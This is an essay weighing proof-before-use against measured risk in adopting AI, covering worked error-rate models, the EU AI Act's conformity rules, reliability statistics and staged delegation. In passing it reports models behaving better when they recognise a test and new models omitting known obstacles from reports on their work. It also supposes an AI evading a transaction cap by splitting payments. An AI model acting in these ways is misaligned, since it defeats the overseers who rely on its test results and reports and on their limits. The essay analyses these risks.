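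The US military's drones are a better example of human control declining without such evidence. Gwern describes an air force that struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve the drones' actions without real review. The cause was a shortage of people rather than a record of success. A single error mattered much less for YouTube, whose system went from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to learning from the effects of its own recommendations.

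Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." Gwern's prediction about agents has held up well so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. Willison's use of Claude Code also fits Gwern's expectation that people check a system less as they use it more.

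### AI that arrives by default

Many people never decide to adopt an AI system, because a company adds it to a product they already use. Declining it may mean finding a setting or changing products, while accepting it takes no effort. Trust might still matter if companies compete on it. *DRCF consumer attitudes* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that device makers, app stores and operating-system companies may compete to offer a more trustworthy environment for AI. They would do the vetting that users don't do. But the CCIA also cites polling in which about 5% of voters gave priority to AI's impact on society, against 55% for inflation and the cost of living. Voters with other worries can still care whether their phone is safe, but companies have less reason to compete on trustworthiness if few customers pay attention to it.

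Employers make similar decisions for their staff when they tell them to use AI by default. The economist Joshua Gans analyses this kind of adoption in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). "Jagged" refers to AI that does very well on one task and fails on another that looks almost the same. Gans imagines tasks along a line, with an AI system that has the correct answers at scattered points. It estimates the answers in between, and its expected error is largest midway between two points. The user can't see where the points are, so she has to decide whether to use the system before she knows how reliable it will be on the task she gets.

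Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though it looks safe to an engineer who calculates an average of 5. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Users likewise meet a system's weaknesses more often than they would expect from a simple average of its gaps, because the large gaps contain more of the tasks.

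In the full model the known points lie at random, with an average of λ points per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ. Expected squared error within a gap is a sixth of its length, which gives an average of 1/(3λ) over all tasks. The user's tolerance for error is q, which is high where mistakes are cheap or easy to check. Her payoff from using the system on a task is 1 minus the squared error divided by q, and not using it gives zero. She therefore adopts when

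q ≥ 1/(3λ).

This is the firm's break-even rule with squared error instead of a count of wrong answers. Her decision depends only on the average, so once she adopts the system, she also relies on it for tasks where she would refuse its help if she could see how unreliable it was.

In the worked example, suppose the system gets 1% of easy tasks and 16% of hard ones wrong, and a fifth of the firm's tasks are hard. The overall error rate is 4%, so a firm that can't tell the tasks apart makes an average of $3.20 per task and is right to adopt the system. But it loses an average of $47.20 per hard task. If it could recognise those tasks and keep them for its staff, it would avoid that loss and still make an average of $15.80 per easy task.

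The user in Gans's model knows the average error she will face, but many adopters don't. Suppose another system gets 2% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones wrong. On the firm's mix of tasks, its error rate is 10% and the firm loses $22 a task. But if only 5% of the tasks in the developer's test are hard, the published error rate is 4%, and the system appears to make the firm $3.20 a task. So even if the developer reports its results honestly and the firm calculates correctly, the firm will adopt a system that loses it money.

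The model also partly supports the view that distrust holds adoption back. A user who knows that the system's average performance is too poor will reject it entirely, even if it would be valuable on the tasks it does well, so adoption can be too cautious as well as too hasty. Improving the system doesn't remove the unevenness. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance walked.

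### Incentives and behaviour

People don't always do what these mechanisms give them reason to do, and they also face opposing incentives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push firms and states to take risks they would rather avoid, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, so the effect has to be established in each setting. A court that makes the firm pay for all the harm it causes raises s to 1. If customers leave after a bad error, a firm can lose more business by adopting than by staying out.

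Much of the support for this view is from models and expert opinion. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, expected market forces to push firms to release AI models even when the firms knew that great harm was probable. The expert thought the car and chemical industries had done the same. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns developers, and a firm that buys an AI system may benefit less from it and risk more.

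In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to competitive pressure. The main analysis covered 338 people, who played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased their risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

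Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This roughly fits the argument about rivals. But only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so players who were behind had less to fear from it, and this rule may explain part of the result. Participants also played the role of AI developers, and did not have to decide whether to rely on a system that somebody else had made.

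Records of real adoption avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. The programmers in Stack Overflow's figures used AI more as they trusted it less, but they may have been following their rivals, passing errors on to their customers or checking the code. A more informative case would be a firm that knows its system's error rate is 10%, pays for every error itself, sees the errors at once and has no rival that uses AI. None of these mechanisms gives such a firm a reason to adopt. If firms whose rivals use AI, or whose customers pay for the errors, adopted the same system much more often, that would be evidence that the incentives matter.

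## The view that proof should come before use

People who hold that proof should come before use want someone to show that an AI system works before a firm adopts it. By proof they mean evidence about performance in the intended use that is strong enough to rule out a failure rate above a stated limit, though it need not give certainty. They can accept that firms often adopt systems they don't trust, and many would call that the reason for having a rule requiring proof. A firm that adopts a system because its rivals have, or because other people bear the consequences of its errors, has not shown that the system works.

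### Reasons for asking first

The firm in the worked example chose its system, and if it pays for every error, it is risking its own money. But a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects didn't choose the program, gets none of the $20 it saves, and may never learn of the mistake. Many of the systems that worry regulators also affect people who didn't choose them. The European Commission's examples include AI that assesses whether somebody can have a medical treatment, a job or a loan to buy a flat. A court can make the firm pay afterwards, but only if the applicant suspects the program and can show what it did.

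A firm also can't easily stop relying on an AI system once it has dismissed its clerks and the system's wrong answers are in its contracts. If the firm had found the errors before adopting the system, it would have lost only the savings it hoped for.

Sellers also know more about a system than buyers do. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the card gave "barely any details" about the company's internal test for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They said it omitted even the number of questions.

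Fortune also reports that some experts suspect developers of rerunning tests under different conditions to get better scores. If a system's true error rate is 4%, the best of five independent 100-question tests would show an error rate of about 1.9% on average. A buyer who saw only the best result would have no way to correct for the other four.

### Medicines and aircraft

Medicine is the usual model for proof before use. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that a new drug works.

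Companies usually try a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, and then compare it with another treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of people. This order limits how many people an unexpected side effect can hurt, and the participants have agreed to take the risk. The pill a patient buys ten years later also contains the same chemical the company tested, whereas an AI system rarely stays the same for that long.

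*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is warranted because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even at one failure per billion hours, each critical system, of which an aircraft has many, would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in the fleet over that time.

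But the target doesn't cover software faults. According to the industry's certification guidelines, no available method could estimate the probability of such faults with enough confidence. Certifiers instead check whether the manufacturer followed good practice when it wrote, tested and documented the software. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority as admitting that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

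Airliners have become very safe under this arrangement, so evidence of good practice has some value, but it is weaker than a measured failure rate. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification, and a badly designed flight-control function then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this principle to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission, a provider (usually the developer) must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. The Act requires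 an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that the assessor depends on the kind of system. A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
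| Biometrics | Identifying people by their faces at a distance | The provider or a notified body if the provider follows official standards in full, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws | AI in medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

In most of the sensitive uses, the company that sells the system also examines it. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design process. The seller therefore keeps most of its advantage over the buyer. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly assessment, objects that the law gives critical regulatory tasks to AI providers "without adequate oversight". The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses, but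 it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies yet, although the Act's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, do. The requirements for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them by 16 months, and it gave AI in regulated products another year. The official reason was that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. The European Commission says the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline.

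The EU postponed the requirement to prove compliance, which was reasonable because no one had yet agreed what would count as proof. But companies can go on selling the systems in the meantime, whereas a strict version of the principle would have postponed their use as well.

Many of these systems may never have to pass an assessment. Under the amended law, a system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A single unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives other providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the system safer.

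The Act also focuses less on trust than its supporters' language suggests. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act aims to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for people's trust in AI.

### What a clean record can show

Even a conscientious assessor can only get so much from a test. Suppose a system has an unknown failure rate p and completes n independent tasks without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians often look for the rate at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

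(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the company can rule out a rate above one in 1,000. It can't rule out one in 2,000, which would mean 500 cases among a million patients. The rule also shows why Reuel and Hardy wanted to know the number of questions in OpenAI's test. A perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of 3%, while a perfect score on 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.03%.

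The firm in the worked example breaks even at one error in 21 tasks, so it needs about 63 tasks without an error before it can be confident that the system is worth using. At ten tasks a week, that takes a little over six weeks. But a system with a 4% error rate, which would make the firm money, has only about an 8% chance of passing this test. To avoid rejecting most of the systems worth having, the firm has to allow some errors and check about 700 tasks, which is how many it needs to tell a 4% error rate from a 6% one.

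If an error costs $400,000 instead of $400, the system is worth using only if it fails less than about once in 20,000 tasks. The firm would then need 60,000 tasks without an error, which would take 115 years at ten a week.

### Test-driving

Fatal car crashes are one such rare failure. American drivers cover nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, they would have to cover about 275 million miles without a single death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

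That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. About 96 people would die over that distance. Safer cars would need even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

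Less serious accidents are much easier to study. There were 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles, so a company could show that its cars do no worse by driving about four million miles without an injury. The distance needed also depends on the required confidence. At the 50% level that car makers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. A regulator who asks for proof before use therefore has to say which harm the proof must cover and how sure the company must be.

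Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. They called for new test methods and for rules that change as the technology develops. Robotaxi companies have since built up longer records, but largely by carrying passengers.

### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general argument 23 years earlier. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical safety requirements when everything around it had to meet them, and they asked whether anyone could show that a program met the strictest ones. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer has no prior opinion about that rate, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

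t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 faultless hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion faultless hours, which is about 114,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies of the program running at once, this would take 114 years.

An observer may have good reasons to start with more confidence than this. The author of a post in the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose own research revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, makes this point about cars. Nobody would build one without taking abundant precautions, so test-driving adds to confidence that already exists. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for this with two numbers, a and b, that describe the observer's opinion before the test. The chance of running for a further time t becomes

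((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

When a is 1, the observer initially gives the program an even chance of running for b hours. After a test of t₀ hours, that figure rises to b + t₀. A 1,000-hour test adds only 1,000 hours, so an observer who ends up expecting a million hours must have expected 999,000 at the start. The test contributed almost nothing to this confidence, so the observer needs some other justification for it.

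The developer's record is one possible form of proof. If a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met the standard, an observer with no other information should put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, so the next product has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. That risk is far too high for an airliner, and even this figure rests on the optimistic assumption that somebody knows the first ten products met the standard.

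Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

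Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers could keep using computers in dangerous places but should stop claiming levels of reliability they couldn't demonstrate. Their argument is a problem for anyone who wants proof before use, because a regulator who insists on proving an extremely low failure rate by testing has in effect banned the system. It is less of an obstacle where failures are more frequent and less serious, because checking sixty-three tasks, or even a few thousand, is easy.

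### Why AI is harder to test

All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI because people use it for so many kinds of work. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The trials must also be independent. A thousand versions of nearly the same question may amount to only a few trials, since a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

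New versions of a model weaken the evidence from old ones. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days later. A firm that completes ten tasks a week would complete about 107 in that time. Even if the old model made no mistakes, the firm could only have shown that the model's error rate was below about 2.8% before the new one arrived. The old record is still some evidence about the new model, as it would be for a car with updated software, but the new model can be worse in particular ways. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work.

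Recent models also show more signs of recognising that they are being tested, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6.2 Astra in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results no longer represent how it behaves in use, and more testing of the same kind won't fix that.

For some tasks, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can count the errors. A manager may ask an AI system which of two suppliers to choose and never find out how the other one would have done. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing whether such a recommendation stays the same when the question changes. The tester first asks the same question several times, then changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two suppliers. Next, the tester makes the question more specific, for example by adding that the firm needs delivery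 within a week, and finally moves to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two steps gets no support. If it stays the same in both, its rating rises with each later step it passes.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure on 100 choices between two options, across 22 topics. For all seven models, people tended to agree more on recommendations with higher ratings, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. Another 40 choices had ratings that experts had assigned or checked in advance. As those ratings increased, the procedure's average rating rose or stayed level for all six models tested.

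This is useful evidence of stability and agreement, but a model can give the same bad advice every time. The procedure is better at exposing a recommendation that nobody should rely on than at proving that one is right. If the model picks whichever supplier comes first in the question, the manager learns not to rely on its choice but still doesn't know which supplier is better.

### Other kinds of evidence

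People who want proof before use can reply that testing was never supposed to be the only evidence. A formal proof can establish that a program has a property for every possible input, including inputs that no tester would think of. Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in such proofs. The first is that a proof can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem. The second, more fundamental weakness is that a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A firm could prove that its software never sends a payment above $4,000, but not that it always chooses the right supplier, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a supplier the right one.

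A proof of the first kind can still make testing much easier. Suppose the errors that cost $400,000 are all mistaken payments, and a simple, proven limit caps each one at $4,000. The system is then worth using if it fails less than about once in 200 tasks, and to test for that the firm needs about 600 tasks without an error instead of 60,000. That takes a little over a year instead of 115. The proof doesn't show how often the AI system is wrong, but the firm no longer needs to know that so precisely.

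Engineers have long used this approach. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear power under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer, it had to have separate safety mechanisms. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a later development, in which the right design reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic. In the basic version, a complicated system has a second one beside it that is simple enough to be free of faults. If the first fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the second contains any fault, both will fail together at most once in a million demands.

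Using a second AI system as the backup works less well, because both may fail on the same hard tasks. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did this. In the previous section's example, an AI system is wrong on 1% of easy tasks and 16% of hard ones, which make up a fifth of all tasks, so it is wrong on 4% overall. If two such systems' errors were unrelated across all tasks, both would be wrong on 0.16% of them. But because both make more errors on hard tasks, they would both be wrong on 0.52%, more than three times as many, even if their errors were unrelated within each group.

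Monitored trials can supply evidence about real use. The AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before the conformity assessment, and the 2026 amendment extended this to AI in products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission, a trial can last six months and be extended by another six. The provider must submit a plan to the authorities, and the plan counts as approved if they don't answer within 30 days. Participants must give informed consent, the trial must not harm them, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the results. If a system did ten tasks a week for the full year without an error, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.6%.

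*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) argues that the law's usual signs of trustworthiness are not expected to be adequate in such trials, and that trust there depends on the participants. This seems right, since a trial exists to produce evidence the provider doesn't yet have. Participants in a drug trial take a similar risk, but they can agree to it even when the harm may be permanent, if the possible benefit justifies it. The AI Act's condition that results be reversible protects participants better, but it also means a provider can't use these trials to learn directly how often its system causes irreversible harm, the kind that makes the strongest case for proof before use.

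## The view that relying without earned trust can be a reasonable risk

Waiting for proof also costs money. The firm in the worked example has to test about 700 tasks to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6%, which takes 16 months at ten tasks a week. If the rate turns out to be 4%, the firm has passed up about $2,200 by waiting. It could instead have used the system from the first week, paid $400 for each error, and stopped if errors came too often.

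Supporters of this view think the size and spread of the possible losses matter more than how confident anyone feels. In their view, a firm takes a measured risk if it weighs the likely gains and losses and limits the worst loss before relying on a system that hasn't earned trust. Low confidence is then a reason to check the system's work or lower the stakes, and only sometimes a reason not to use it.

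### Checking as a third option

The basic rule compares using a system with not using it. Suppose the firm can also check each answer for $5, and that the check catches 80% of errors. A caught error costs nothing more, because the firm throws the answer away. With an error rate of p, the average result per task is

(1 − p) × $20 − 0.2 × p × $400 − $5 = $15 − p × $100.

Without checks it is $20 − p × $420.

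| Error rate | Average without checks | Average with checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15.80 | $14.00 | Use without checks |
| 4% | $3.20 | $11.00 | Use with checks |
| 10% | −$22.00 | $5.00 | Use with checks |
| 20% | −$64.00 | −$5.00 | Don't use |

The firm does best to use the system without checking its output when the error rate is below about 1.6%, because errors are then too rare to justify spending $5 to check each task. Between 1.6% and 15%, using the system with checks is profitable, and above 15% the firm should not use it. A firm can therefore make money from a system that it knows is wrong one time in ten, provided it checks the output.

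Higher stakes have a similar effect to a higher error rate. At an error rate of 4%, the firm should skip the check if an error costs less than about $156, check if it costs up to $1,775, and refuse beyond that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this pattern holds under certain conditions for AI agents that act on stored information. In their example, an agent remembers a shipping address from 60 days ago. It can send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

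They also show that when the stakes are high enough, even a confirmation from an imperfect check can't justify going ahead. In the worked example, that happens when an error costs more than $2,400. Wang and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment where some of the stored information was out of date. Harm occurred in 69% of runs when the agent always went ahead, 28% when it checked everything it could, and 7% when a program chose which checks to run and could also decline to act. The agents completed about three quarters of their tasks under both of the more careful policies.

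A firm may also be able to judge individual answers. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers a user who has a cheap signal of whether an answer is right and a costly but reliable way to find out. The best policy is to accept answers that look good enough, discard those that look bad enough, and pay for the reliable check only on the rest. In the worked example, if a perfect check cost $5, the firm would accept answers with more than a 98.75% chance of being right and discard those with less than a 25% chance.

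All of this depends on the cost of checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this cost matters more than the error rate in determining whether AI is worth using. If each check cost $15, using AI with checks would pay only at error rates between 4.7% and 5%, so the firm would in effect have to choose between using it unchecked and not using it. Checking fields extracted from a form costs much less than extracting them, so a tool can pay even if somebody reviews every result. When the work is mostly judgement, checking a decision costs nearly as much as making it. *The Checking Problem* therefore advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations.

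Thorough checks can cost more than they save. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who finds the obvious errors first and needs increasingly expensive methods, such as repeating the work or consulting an expert, to find the rest. Suppose the firm could catch 95% of errors instead of 80% by spending another $5. The extra $5 would be worthwhile only at error rates above 8.3%.

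A check is also worthless if no result could change what the firm does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) put seven AI models in the manager's position, in 324 scenarios where they had to decide when to rely on an imperfect partner. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip a test, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 of them. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all of its decisions correctly, so an AI system can make these decisions well.

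### Learning from a short record

The firm still has to estimate p. Suppose it begins with no opinion and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It then tests the system on n independent tasks, verifies every answer fully, and finds no errors. Its expected error rate is now

1 / (n + 2).

The firm's average result falls in a straight line as p rises, so the firm can decide using this expected rate alone. Before any test, the rate is 50%, which is too high even for checked use. After 5 clean tasks it is 1/7, or 14.3%, and checked use is worthwhile. After 63 it is 1/65, or about 1.5%, just under the 1.6% limit, and the firm can drop the checks. A firm that wanted 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1.6% would need about 190 clean tasks.

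The firm that stops checking after 63 tasks takes a larger chance of being wrong. There is about a 36% chance that the true error rate is above 1.6%, in which case the firm should have kept checking. But most such mistakes cost little. If the true rate is 3%, the firm makes $7.40 a task instead of $12. It loses money only if the rate is above 4.8%, and the chance of that is about 4%. People who want proof before relying on a system try to make a wrong decision unlikely, while people who take measured risks also consider how much a wrong decision would cost.

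If the firm finds one error in the first 63 tasks, the expected error rate doubles to 3.1%, and the firm should keep checking until it has checked 127 tasks in total with no second error. The uniform prior is crude because it assigns the same probability to an error rate between 90% and 91% as to one between 1% and 2%. A buyer with good reason to expect a competent product needs fewer tests.

Once the firm moves from full verification to the $5 check, its record becomes weaker evidence, because the check misses a fifth of errors. If the firm never discovers the missed errors, it needs 79 tasks without a caught error, rather than 63, before it can drop the check. This assumes that the check misses errors at random. A reviewer may instead miss every error of one kind, and a system with an error rate of 6% might make only that kind, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The firm would then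 save $5 a task by dismissing the reviewer, but still lose an average of $5.20 a task.

A check can also fail at the same time as the system it checks. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on an answer, with a verifier that can overrule them. The verifier is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases. In one version of the model, a tenth of cases involve a failure that affects both the workers and the verifier, and the verifier is wrong in all of them. Its overall error rate is then 11.8%, almost six times what a test on ordinary cases would show.

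### Rare large losses

Suppose one error in 1,000 costs $1 million instead of the $400 assumed so far. The average error now costs about $1,400, and the highest error rate at which unchecked use is better than no use falls from 4.8% to 1.4%. As with the $400,000 errors in earlier examples, the firm would learn almost nothing about this danger from a short clean record.

A cap on payments, as in the previous section's example, solves most of the problem. If the large errors are all mistaken payments and the firm's bank refuses any payment above $4,000, the average error costs about $404 and the limit for unchecked use returns to 4.7%. A $400 cap would restore that limit completely.

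The spread of losses matters as well as the average. With an error rate of 1% and no cap, the firm makes an average of $5.80 a task, or about $3,000 a year, and has a 0.5% chance each year of losing $1 million. A large bank could take thousands of such gambles and profit overall, but a firm with $200,000 in reserves would go bankrupt the first time it lost.

In an online discussion of AI researcher Rohin Shah's newsletter issue *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (2020), one participant argued that a trading company can profit from an AI model that is not robust or reliable, as long as it limits what it can lose on each trade, for example by letting the model control only a small part of its fund. This was a reply to another participant, who had said that a model must have both qualities before a company can profit from it. The second participant accepted this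 for ordinary software, but said that an AI system powerful enough to transform the world would almost certainly not have a limited downside.

The first participant partly accepted this but concluded, more worryingly, that a company that limits its ordinary losses and ignores safety could find every further investment in its AI profitable until a catastrophe. The other thought a trading system was unlikely to become that powerful without its developers noticing. They agreed, in effect, that limits on ordinary losses can't replace safety once an AI system can cause harm that those limits don't cover.

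A cap must limit the total loss as well as the size of each payment. In the 2016 discussion of AlphaGo, one participant noted that trading software has separate limits on what it can do. Another imagined a system that evaded a limit on transaction size by splitting a transaction in two. In the worked example, an AI agent that sent 250 payments of $4,000 would lose the whole $1 million without breaking the bank's rule. The reply in 2016 was that people would notice and intervene. That is plausible only if the payments take longer than people need to notice them.

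### Treating the system like a junior employee

In the same discussion, Sotala suggested starting an AI system on a junior employee's duties. This is staged delegation, in which the company gives the system more authority as its record grows. Starting with junior duties addresses the co-founder's objection, because companies don't let junior employees make decisions that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

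The firm can start using the system before it has any evidence of how reliable it is. Suppose it first gives the system tasks where an error costs $40 instead of $400. Checked use is then profitable at error rates up to about 54%. A firm with a uniform prior over the error rate expects half the answers to be wrong, so it would expect to make an average of $1 a task. The profit is tiny, but the firm also gets a record of the system's performance, which it can use to decide whether to give it the tasks where an error costs $400.

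The required chance of being right rises with the stakes. For unchecked use, it is 67% when an error costs $40, 95.2% at $400, and 99.995% at $400,000. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a general version of this rule for AI agents. An agent may act alone if its action is likely enough to comply with the organisation's rules, and more severe actions need a higher probability. The agent must ask when it reaches the boundary of its authority, and must decline or hand the decision to someone else beyond it.

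*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages for giving an AI agent more autonomy. The agent first makes recommendations, then plans and works jointly with people, then carries out restricted tasks under human review, and finally works more independently within rules that people can audit. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar progression for hospitals. An AI assistant would start by comparing a conventional program's output with the patient's circumstances and flagging anything suspicious, and would get a more active role only after there was enough evidence that it was reliable.

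The comparison with an employee has limits. An employee who behaves well usually wants to keep the job, and still wants to after a promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents do not face career incentives or penalties as people do. A manager therefore has less reason to expect an agent's good behaviour to continue when its duties change. Chu and Huang add that success with guidance is weak evidence about how well a partner works alone. For example, if a reviewer has corrected an agent's drafts for a year, the firm has learned how well the two work together.

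On the other hand, an AI agent's authority is easier to reduce. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that this authority should be able to shrink as well as grow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep its permissions only as long as its record supports them. If its reputation score dropped suddenly or it did something suspicious, an automatic mechanism would immediately cancel its access and that of any agents to which it had passed work. Cancelling access is workable only if the firm still has someone who can take over the agent's tasks.

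### Releasing AI gradually

OpenAI uses a related argument to defend releasing its models in steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company says it wants people to gain experience with weaker systems while the stakes are fairly low, so that humanity doesn't have only one chance to get the strongest ones right. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company came to this position. OpenAI had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, to arrive as a sudden leap, and it initially withheld an early model, GPT-2, out of caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks that people learn to make each one safe by using the one before.

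OpenAI has acknowledged that this reasoning could stop applying. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift, and the later post mentions limiting a dangerous model to trusted users or controlled settings. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, criticised the later post, saying it subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

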